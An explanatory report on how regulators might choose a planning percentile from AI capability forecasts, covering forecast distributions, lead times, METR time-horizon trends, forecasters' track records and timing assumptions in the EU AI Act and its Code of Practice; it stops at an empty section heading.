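# Choosing a Planning Percentile for AI Capability Forecasts

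## What it means to plan for a percentile

A planning percentile is the point in a range of forecasts that policymakers choose to prepare for. Engineers pick one when they design a sea wall, because nobody knows how high the water will come during the wall's lifetime, and defence ministries pick one when they decide how strong an enemy their forces should be able to face. Regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) have to pick a date. Suppose a regulator wants a laboratory that can test AI models for a dangerous ability before companies release them. The laboratory takes years to set up, and experts disagree about when models will acquire the ability. If the laboratory opens too soon, it will use up money and scarce staff with little to test, but if it opens too late, companies will release dangerous models that nobody outside those companies has examined.

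The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls a version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on thin evidence risk entrenching measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Waiting is harder to defend if the evidence arrives late, as the philosopher Toby Ord expects. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, he argues that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world will very probably last until the transformation is under way, when only hasty responses remain. A regulator therefore has to choose a planning date, or a way to plan without one, while forecasts still span decades.

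### Reading a forecast distribution

A forecast distribution is a forecast that gives a probability to each possible outcome instead of naming one. Here is an invented example. The question is when an AI model will first complete, unaided, projects that would take a skilled person five years. A forecaster who answers at the start of 2027 might spread the probability like this:

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
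|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 3% |
| 2028 | 7% | 10% |
| 2029 | 16% | 26% |
| 2030 | 13% | 39% |
| 2031 | 11% | 50% |
| 2032–2035 | 24% | 74% |
| 2036–2045 | 16% | 90% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | – |

The arrival date is the date when AI first reaches the stated capability. A percentile of the arrival date is the date by which the cumulative chance of arrival reaches that percentage, so the right-hand column gives the percentiles directly. The 10th percentile is the end of 2028, so the forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI will reach the capability by then. The median, or 50th percentile, is the end of 2031. The mode, or single most likely year, is 2029. The tails are the low-probability stretches at either end.

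The mode comes before the median because the distribution is skewed to the right, as most actual AI forecasts are. Arrival cannot happen before today but could be decades away, so the late tail is much longer than the early one. This makes the most likely year a poor guide to planning. The forecaster in the example thinks 2029 likelier than any other year but gives only a 26% chance of arrival by the end of 2029. The mean is no better. If arrivals in the last row came in 2060 on average, the mean would fall in the second half of 2035, nearly four years after the median. If some of that row's 10% stands for "never", the mean is undefined.

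People who confuse these figures can think a forecast has changed when it hasn't. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that several newspapers had compared its old modal year with a newer median-based date and reported the gap as a delay. A journalist who did the same with the table above would report a two-year delay, from 2029 to 2031, in a forecast that had not changed. Ord has a related objection to single numbers, which is that someone who hears "four years" will take it to mean something like three to five, even when the forecaster would not be surprised by one year or twenty-five.

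### Dates and levels

Sea level forecasters usually fix a date and ask how high the water will be, while AI forecasters more often fix a level of ability and ask when models will reach it. Both questions require the same information, and one answer can be converted into the other.

The conversion is easiest to follow with a measure of AI ability that comes in units. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Let C(t) be the longest time horizon that any model has reached by date t, and let T be the date on which that record first reaches five years. A record can rise or stand still, but it cannot fall. So the record reaches five years on or before date t exactly when the record on date t is five years or more, and the two events must have the same probability:

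P(T ≤ t) = P(C(t) ≥ 5 years)

The table gives a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, so there is a 90% chance that the record time horizon on that date is below five years. Five years is therefore the 90th percentile of capability on that date. The 10th percentile of the arrival date and the 90th percentile of capability on that date are the same point in the forecast, stated as a date and as a capability level. Likewise, the 25th percentile of the arrival date corresponds to the 75th percentile of capability on that date, and the median arrival date corresponds to median capability on that date.

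Slangen, Haasnoot and Winter (2022) deliberately made this switch for global sea level in *Rethinking Sea-Level Projections Using Families and Timing Differences*. They sorted 82 projections into eight families by method and asked when the sea would pass a given height instead of how high it would be in 2100. For a rise of half a metre, the families' median dates lie within 20 to 30 years of each other. Beyond one metre, they spread widely. In the family that assumes the most Antarctic ice loss, under the highest-emissions scenario, there is a 5% chance that the sea will have risen a metre by 2069, so one metre is the 95th percentile of that family's projected rise for that year.

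The cautious end of any forecast is the end that demands the most preparation, which means early arrival dates for AI, high water for floods, and strong enemies for defence. A "10th percentile" plan for AI can therefore be as cautious as a "90th percentile" plan for a flood defence, which can be confusing. From here on, a percentile for AI always means a percentile of the arrival date, so a lower number means an earlier date and more urgent preparation.

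### Lead time and the two costs

Lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and having it in working order, ties a percentile to a decision. If the testing laboratory takes two years to set up, a regulator who orders it at the start of 2027 will have it ready at the end of 2028 and, on the forecast above, runs a 10% risk of being late. A regulator who plans for the median can wait until the start of 2030 but runs a 50% risk. The planning percentile is the chance of being late that the regulator is willing to accept.

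If the laboratory takes three years instead, one ordered now will not be working until the end of 2029, when the chance that the capability has arrived is 26%. It is already too late to be ready by the 10th percentile. Long lead times are common in government. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, tried rating whether governments could use various emergency powers and services in the time an AI crisis would allow. In the great majority of cases, they judged that governments could not do so without preparing beforehand. They rated only 13 of 65 such capabilities, each at most twice, and treat the result as tentative.

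A planner can also shorten the lead time. Slangen and colleagues suggest that a cautious coastal authority might prepare early, through regulations or spatial planning for example, so that it can build faster once it has to. An AI regulator could likewise draft the legal powers and recruit a core staff now. If that cut the remaining work from two years to one, the regulator could put off the expensive part for a year at no extra risk. It could also tie that part to a trigger, an observable measurement, fixed in advance, that starts the next step of a plan. The trigger has to go off at least one lead time before the danger arrives.

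The downside of acting early is the burden a measure imposes before anyone needs it. For a laboratory this is mostly the cost of salaries and equipment, but a rule that restricts the release of models can impose a much larger one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, lists compliance costs that large companies bear more easily than start-ups, barriers to open-source work, limits on defensive uses of AI and research that never begins. Policymakers easily give these burdens too little weight because they are spread out and slow to appear, and some are impossible to count.

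Being late allows harm to occur between the arrival of the capability and the day the safeguard works. Sarma and colleagues name dangerous capabilities used without safeguards, high-stakes safety failures, and regulatory chaos. Such harms are vivid and easy to trace to a failure to prepare, so many people conclude that governments should always plan for early arrival. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a careful form of this argument about a period in which AI research done by AI sharply speeds up progress. It argues that much of the useful preparation costs little if the event never comes, and that a government that waits for certainty will act too late. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this but warn that, pushed to an extreme, the argument that being late is far worse than being early can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

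Much of this disagreement seems to arise because people have different measures in mind. The argument for early action is strong for a laboratory, which costs little to keep idle and is useful for other work, but much weaker for a broad restriction on releases. A regulator could consistently plan the laboratory for the 10th percentile and the restriction for the median, because the percentile should depend on how much would be lost by acting too early compared with acting too late. Dutch dike engineers turned this relation into a formula.

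Reversibility, or how easily a government can undo a measure, also matters. A regulator can let a two-year staff contract lapse if the forecast moves back, but removing a statute may require passing another. Some damage from acting late can be repaired, but some cannot, such as the release of a dangerous model whose files anyone can copy. The case for planning near the cautious end is clearest when the measure is easy to undo and the harm is not.

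### Whose percentile it is

The example so far has used one forecaster and one distribution. In practice, a "10th percentile" may come from a computer model, one person's beliefs or the combined view of a group, and the resulting dates can be years apart.

A model's percentile covers only the uncertainty that its builders included. For example, *UKCP18 Marine report* (Palmer, Howard and colleagues, 2018), which presents the British government's official sea-level projections, gives a range of 0.53 to 1.15 metres of sea-level rise for London in 2100 under the highest emissions it considers. The ends of the range are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the model simulations, which would normally leave a 10% chance of an outcome outside it. The report warns that the real chance may be greater, and that nobody can estimate it accurately, mainly because the West Antarctic Ice Sheet could lose ice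 faster than the models allow. An engineer who builds for 1.15 metres therefore can't count on 95% protection, even if emissions follow that scenario.

A forecaster may start from a model and then correct for what it leaves out, as Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project does openly. His median date for the automation of coding is about a year and a half later than the one from his group's model. For AI that outdoes top human experts at nearly all mental work, his median is a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out AI speeding up hardware research and automating the wider economy. By Lifland's estimates, a regulator who used the model's dates would plan for coding automation too early and for the more capable AI too late.

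Combining several forecasters widens the range again. Ord observes that individual experts on AI already have broad distributions and that the expert community as a whole has a broader one. In a hypothetical example, Forecaster A gives a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2028. Forecaster B thinks arrival before 2030 is next to impossible and reaches 10% only at the end of 2033. If the regulator averages their probabilities with equal weight, the pooled 10th percentile is the end of 2028, which is A's 20th percentile and a date B would dismiss. If the regulator averages their 10th-percentile dates instead, the result is the end of 2030. Either method could be described as "taking the experts' 10th percentile", but the results differ by two years.

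### Deep uncertainty and the four rules

The equal weights were a choice, and if the regulator trusted B three times as much as A, the pooled chance by the end of 2028 would drop to 5%. Nobody can use past performance to set the weights because, as Sarma and colleagues note, forecasters have no track record on an event that has not yet happened. Analysts call this deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the possible outcomes. AI plausibly meets all three conditions, since even people who agreed on the date could disagree about how bad a year's delay to a useful technology would be.

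Under deep uncertainty, a plan can fail even when its makers have chosen a sensible point in the forecast, because their model of the event may be wrong. Mengesha and colleagues recall that pandemic influenza topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020. When a pandemic came, people without symptoms spread the virus, which the preparations had not allowed for.

There are four well-developed rules for making a choice in these conditions. Only the expected-value rule needs a full set of probabilities from the start. Under that rule, a planner chooses the option with the lowest probability-weighted average cost. Under minimax regret, a planner calculates each option's regret in each possible future, meaning how much more it would cost than the best option for that future, and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts test options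 against many futures, find where each one fails, and ask how likely those futures would have to be to change the choice. In info-gap analysis, a planner starts from a best estimate and chooses the option that can tolerate the largest error in it while still meeting a set requirement.

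## What AI capability forecasts say and how they have fared

All four rules need something to work on, even if it is only a set of futures worth testing, and for AI most of that material comes from a few groups of forecasters. The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed dates. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, and its members revise their forecasts every few months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder". They define it as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. These were their percentiles in August 2026:

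| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters work together and read the same evidence. Their dates differ by five months at the 10th percentile, a little over two years at the median and forty years at the 90th. The early dates probably depend mostly on how fast AI is improving now, which all three can see, while the late dates depend on whether something stops the trend. A planner who prepares for the 10th percentile therefore hardly needs to choose among the three forecasts. But two of the 10th-percentile dates are now a month away, so a safeguard that takes longer than that to put in place cannot be ready by then.

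Their simplest method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate for August 2026 was 2. He thinks the part above 1 doubles every five months and that an uplift of 20 would amount to an Automated Coder. Growing that part from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. But the starting figure is uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, found uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it considers biased downward, while staff at the AI company Anthropic reported about 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, starting at 4 gives autumn 2027 and starting at 1.04 gives spring 2030.

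### The November revision

Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, Kokotajlo's median was two years earlier than it had been in the winter.

Then METR estimated, with access to internal data, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the model of Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of the group's forecasters now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best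 human researchers without AI. It is a later milestone than the Automated Coder, so the new date is not directly comparable with those in the August table. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, so his forecast for that milestone moved earlier by about a year or more in under three months, and his colleagues' forecasts moved further.

Most of that shift rests on one report about one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. METR's simpler extrapolations put the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Forecasters outside METR had rated a sharp acceleration unlikely. In a pilot study cited by Bengio and colleagues, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years of progress would soon fit into two. Superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on other questions, gave 8%.

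Every date from the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody, including a regulator reading the forecast, deliberately slows AI down. The August figures are for development "as fast as is technically feasible", and the November ones assume no substantial slowdown.

### Surveys, a forecasting site and an expert panel

Larger groups give later dates. The best-known survey is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, although the two milestones sound alike. The answers are also three years old, and changing the wording of a question can move an answer by 10 to 15 years.

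On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast public questions, the median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2031 in February 2026, and the 25th percentile was 2027, according to JLW Newsletter's *AGI Timelines* (2026). To meet the question's definition of AGI, a single system must withstand hostile questioning by people trying to identify it as a machine, show expert knowledge in many fields, and have enough robotic skill to assemble a car from instructions. The median was already October 2031 in 2023, down from 2057 a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

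The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts monthly questions to 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In spring 2026 the organisers asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. They defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

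Those dates assume the panel agrees this century, so a planner has to account for the 20% chance that it doesn't. The overall chance of agreement by 2039 is then about 20% (0.8 × 0.25). It reaches 50% at the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast (0.5 ÷ 0.8), around 2057. These estimates are rough because the published figures are medians of different people's answers.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the LEAP and Metaculus forecasts, which also depends on who answers. The Metaculus date is much earlier even though its question, unlike LEAP's, requires robotics.

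Ord, in his essay for Forethought, suggests that mixing the experts' distributions together is a reasonable approach. His own forecast, for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years after he wrote. As with Forecasters A and B, whoever expects AI soonest largely determines the early end of a mixture. By November 2027, Kokotajlo's forecast reaches 50%, and Halstead's and Lifland's have each passed 10%, so an equal mixture of the three gives at least 23%. If a regulator gives these three only half the weight and gives the other half to someone who expects nothing before 2035, the new mixture still gives more than 11% by November 2027. Its 10th percentile therefore falls before the end of that month, though its median could move by many years.

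### METR's time-horizon trend

Much of the evidence behind the early dates comes from METR's measurements of time horizons on software tasks. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, faster than before. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the longer run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

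Extending the trend gives an arrival date for the capability in the earlier invented example, a project that takes a skilled person five years. At 2,000 working hours a year, the project takes 10,000 hours, which is 8.5 doublings from 27 hours. The horizon reaches that length in mid-2029 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or in late 2031 at the old pace of about seven months per doubling.

By the same arithmetic, errors in the doubling time matter far more than errors in the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the arrival date by about four months. The doubling time moved by less than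 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias ErnestScribbler could not test.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) refitted the results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth look better than it was. It cannot explain the speed-up since March 2025, because the best models had already passed the easier range by then.

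It is less clear whether the trend carries over to other work. Companies can train models intensively on tasks that a computer can mark, but much of research can't be marked that way. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Cotra suspects in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that many very long software projects are bundles of shorter tasks. If so, an AI that reliably handles 80 hours of work might, with good record-keeping, manage projects of almost any size, and a five-year horizon would be too strict a test.

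### How the forecasts have fared

Most forecasters have underestimated AI. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and three years later the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first results. On three tests of language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved, and experts had given 24.6%. The same people had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply sceptical of technology.

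Later forecasters made the same mistake over shorter periods. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews his own forecasts and other people's. In 2025 he expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with checkable answers, and he was more optimistic than most. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

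LEAP's panellists also underestimated the pace of progress. In April and May 2026, they forecast the longest time horizon that AI models would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

Todd attributes his misses partly to how he handled uncertainty about the trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and nobody could tell in early 2025 whether it would stay fast, so he often forecast halfway between the faster trend and the slower earlier one. The midpoint is a sensible median, but the interval around it has to include both trends, and his intervals did not always do so.

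Forecasts one year ahead have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the results. They expected 40% on FrontierMath and 1.1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and the results were 40.7% and 1.13. They overestimated progress at fixing real software bugs (88% against 81%) and underestimated it on cybersecurity competition tasks (62% against 82%). Their largest error was on revenue, where they expected three AI companies to make a combined $16 billion and the actual total was $30.4 billion. These forecasters were unusual, since half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

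*AI 2027* erred the other way, predicting faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised that to 75%, and by August, with Halstead, to between 70% and 90%. Company valuations and bug-fixing scores lagged, while revenue ran slightly ahead. The scenario was always on the early side because it depicted something near the most likely course in a skewed forecast, which comes before the median. So AI has moved more slowly than the best-known aggressive scenario but faster than nearly everyone else expected.

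Median forecasts are little help in judging calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match what happens. Judging it requires a range or a probability given in advance, and few forecasters have provided one.

| Forecast | Stated chance or range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 |
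| Experts, 2022: the same | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| LEAP experts: AI solves, or does much to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | 20% | Apparent solution in September 2026, awaiting formal validation |
| Todd: the same, by the end of 2027 | 7% | Apparent solution in September 2026, awaiting formal validation |
| Todd, 2025: five forecasts with ranges | Five ranges | Two results far above the range, three inside it so far |
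| Cotra, January 2026: longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 15 to 40 hours (20th to 80th percentile) | 27 hours in November |
| Kokotajlo's model, August 2026: AI speeds up progress at least 1.7 times by November | Under 4% | About 1.7 times, inferred from METR's estimate |

The LEAP odds in the table come from a report by Aigazine. Cotra's entry shows the risk of over-correcting. In March, after one strong model, she called her range much too low and guessed the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure is back near her original median of 24 hours, although METR had by then added harder tasks, so the two numbers do not measure quite the same thing.

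In every miss in the table, AI reached a milestone sooner or scored higher than forecast. The pattern is worrying, but the sample is tiny. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known outcomes, and most of those have nothing to do with AI. If Todd's ranges were meant to hold 80% of the time, a calibrated forecaster would still miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time. The outcomes also depend on one another, since a single burst of progress in mathematics accounts for four of the seven rows and one of Todd's two misses. People are also more likely to write about a forecast when the outcome surprised them.

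### What a stated 10th percentile is worth

The true chance of arrival by a forecaster's "10th percentile" date may be quite different from 10%. The invented forecast from earlier, counting from the start of 2027, had a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and 26% by the end of 2029. If AI progresses one and a half times as fast as the forecaster assumed, three years of expected progress takes two, so the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is 26%. If progress is only two-thirds as fast, the true 10th percentile is the end of 2029. A regulator who accepts a 10% risk of being late could unknowingly face more than twice that risk, or could rush to prepare a year earlier than necessary.

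The record suggests moving most survey and panel forecasts to earlier dates, but it supports no clear correction to the AI Futures Project, whose scenario overestimated the pace of progress and whose model then underestimated it. Nobody can check these judgements against the milestone itself, and Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who is well calibrated on next year's test scores may be badly calibrated on a vaguer question about the 2030s. The little evidence on this is discouraging. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-run risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. A good record of forecasting benchmarks therefore doesn't show whose 10th percentile to trust.

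### The case against using these probabilities at all

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can base probabilities on past accidents, and astronomers can base the odds of an asteroid strike on physics. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so forecasters rely on judgement, and in the 2022 tournament their judgements differed by a factor of 100 or more.

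A good track record doesn't make the numbers reliable either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true odds, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show from the results which one is better. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that someone's hunch is not such a reason.

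Narayanan and Kapoor exempt forecasts of AI milestones from this criticism and think they can be useful. Narayanan is also a co-author of the LEAP paper. Their complaint about milestones is with how they are defined. Metaculus forecasters once gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

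The statistical problem also shrinks quickly away from the extreme tail. If events that forecasters give a 10% chance really happen 30% of the time, about 25 independent questions would have an 80% chance of exposing the error. Forecasters could collect that many within a few years if they stated their percentiles and chose questions that did not all depend on the same burst of progress. The 10th percentile of an arrival date is poorly tested today, but unlike a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction, it can be tested.

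Another reply, which applies to both kinds of forecast, is that a government cannot avoid having a view. If it doesn't build a testing laboratory, it is acting as though early arrival were unlikely, or as though being late would do little harm. Stating the probability at least lets other people argue with it. Ord makes a similar point with a mayor who hears that there is a 20% chance the volcano beside the town will erupt next year. The mayor cannot carry on as normal merely because experts also find it credible that it won't. This answers the claim that unreliable numbers are useless. It does less to answer the political point, which is strongest where a burdensome restriction rests on a forecast that reasonable people reject.

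### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a flood forecast, an AI forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. Sarma and colleagues compare this effect with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate. Chip companies began to plan around it, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasts of early AGI may likewise attract money and talent that bring the date forward.

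Forecasts can also delay the arrival of the capabilities they predict. Lifland and colleagues published their November dates with a call for an industry-wide pause and an international agreement. If governments and companies agreed to one, the Superhuman AI Researcher would not arrive in 2027, and the forecast would look wrong to anyone who forgot that it was conditional. So the arrival date that a regulator needs depends partly on what the regulator does. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters for conditional dates, one for each policy under consideration.

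Such dates require a forecast of politics as well as technology, and forecasters have a poorer record on politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed Kokotajlo's well-known 2021 essay about the years to 2026 and found that its technical predictions mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. *AI 2027* had China merging its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. A regulator who wants a date that allows for a possible slowdown must add a guess about politics to the capability forecast, and that guess is probably the weaker of the two.

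## What AI rules and policy advice assume about timing

Lawmakers and AI companies have already written rules for advanced AI without a 10th percentile that everyone trusts, and almost none of the rules mention a probability. Each rule takes effect on a calendar date, when a model passes a certain size, or when someone at a company judges that a danger is close. Comparing when a rule takes effect with a forecast shows roughly what chance of being late its writers accepted, knowingly or not.

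### Europe's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses one if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The duties began in August 2025. For models released before then, companies have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

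The Act sets its threshold as an amount of computing, so drafting it did not require a forecast of when AI would become dangerous. But a fixed threshold stays manageable only if few companies are above it at any one time. The experts who drafted the Act's guidance for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to a statement by their chairs that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, and in July 2025 the chairs warned that it could cover hundreds within a few years.

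Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, had put numbers on this three months earlier. They projected how much computing power the world will have for AI, what share companies will spend on training, and how that share divides between large and small models, then ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying inputs. These are their totals for models above 10²⁵ FLOP:

| End of year | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
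|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 32 | 45 | 64 |
| 2026 | 51 | 77 | 119 |
| 2027 | 76 | 117 | 201 |
| 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |

Epoch AI had counted 30 such models by April 2025, six of them new in the previous two months. At a steady three a month, the total would now be about 90, a little above the forecast's median for the end of 2026 and well inside its interval. This extrapolation gives no sign that the forecast ran high. The interval deserves less trust than its label suggests, because although it contained every past count that Kumar and Manning checked, from 2020 to 2023, they had fitted their forecasting model to data from the same years. They also warn that their database misses some models, which lowers the medians.

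The forecast matters for staffing at the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties. The chairs wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. By the end of 2028, a unit of 100 would have about one person per model at the 5th percentile, three for every five models at the median, and one for every three at the 95th. These ratios are crude because older models need less attention, some models on the list will never go on sale in Europe, and companies that modify other people's models may add to the total. Still, the cautious choice is to plan for the high count, since a unit that hires for the median would have about half the people it needs if the count reached 306. Hiring also takes a long time, and the chairs thought the Commission would have to change its pay and recruitment rules before it could attract enough technical experts.

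Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models each year until 2028, so the workload would hardly grow. The drawback is that a model would no longer be covered once larger models overtook it, even if it could still help someone make a pathogen.

The chairs proposed reviewing the guidance every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. At its current pace, the time horizon will grow about a hundredfold between reviews, so a two-year cycle suits a regulator who expects slower progress.

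### Forecasts and margins in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety chapter, which comes closer than any other current rule to asking for a forecast distribution. Companies that sign must define tiers of risk, based mainly on what their models can do. For each risk, they must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds "the highest systemic risk tier already reached". The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions", and companies must explain the assumptions behind them.

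The phrase "reasonably foresee" is the weak point, because a company could take it to mean the date by which a new tier is more likely than not, or the first date at which the chance is high enough to worry about. In the invented forecast from earlier, a company could report the end of 2031 under the median reading or the end of 2028 under the 10th-percentile reading, and comply either way. Submitting the whole distribution removes the ambiguity, but a company that submits a range can choose where the range starts. Each company also defines its own tiers, so the AI Office cannot simply compare one company's dates with another's. Signatories must give the office their unredacted frameworks, though, so it can keep the estimates and later check them against what happened.

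The chapter deals with the remaining uncertainty by requiring companies to add a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties", including "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The latter is a measure of calibration, so a company whose earlier estimates put capabilities later than they arrived ought to widen its margin. But the chapter doesn't specify the size of the margin or how to calculate it.

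The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires a company reviewing its own framework to consider how it expects to develop its models over the next 12 months. On METR's current trend, the time horizon would grow about tenfold in that time. The chapter's recital on precaution calls for "extrapolation of current adoption rates and research and development trajectories", but extending the current trend usually gives a date near the middle of the forecast. A planner who wants the cautious end has to allow for a faster trend. By Greenblatt's figures, someone who extended the 2024 pace for a year would have expected the time horizon to grow about fourfold, whereas the 2025 pace gives more than sixfold.

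### Anthropic's thresholds

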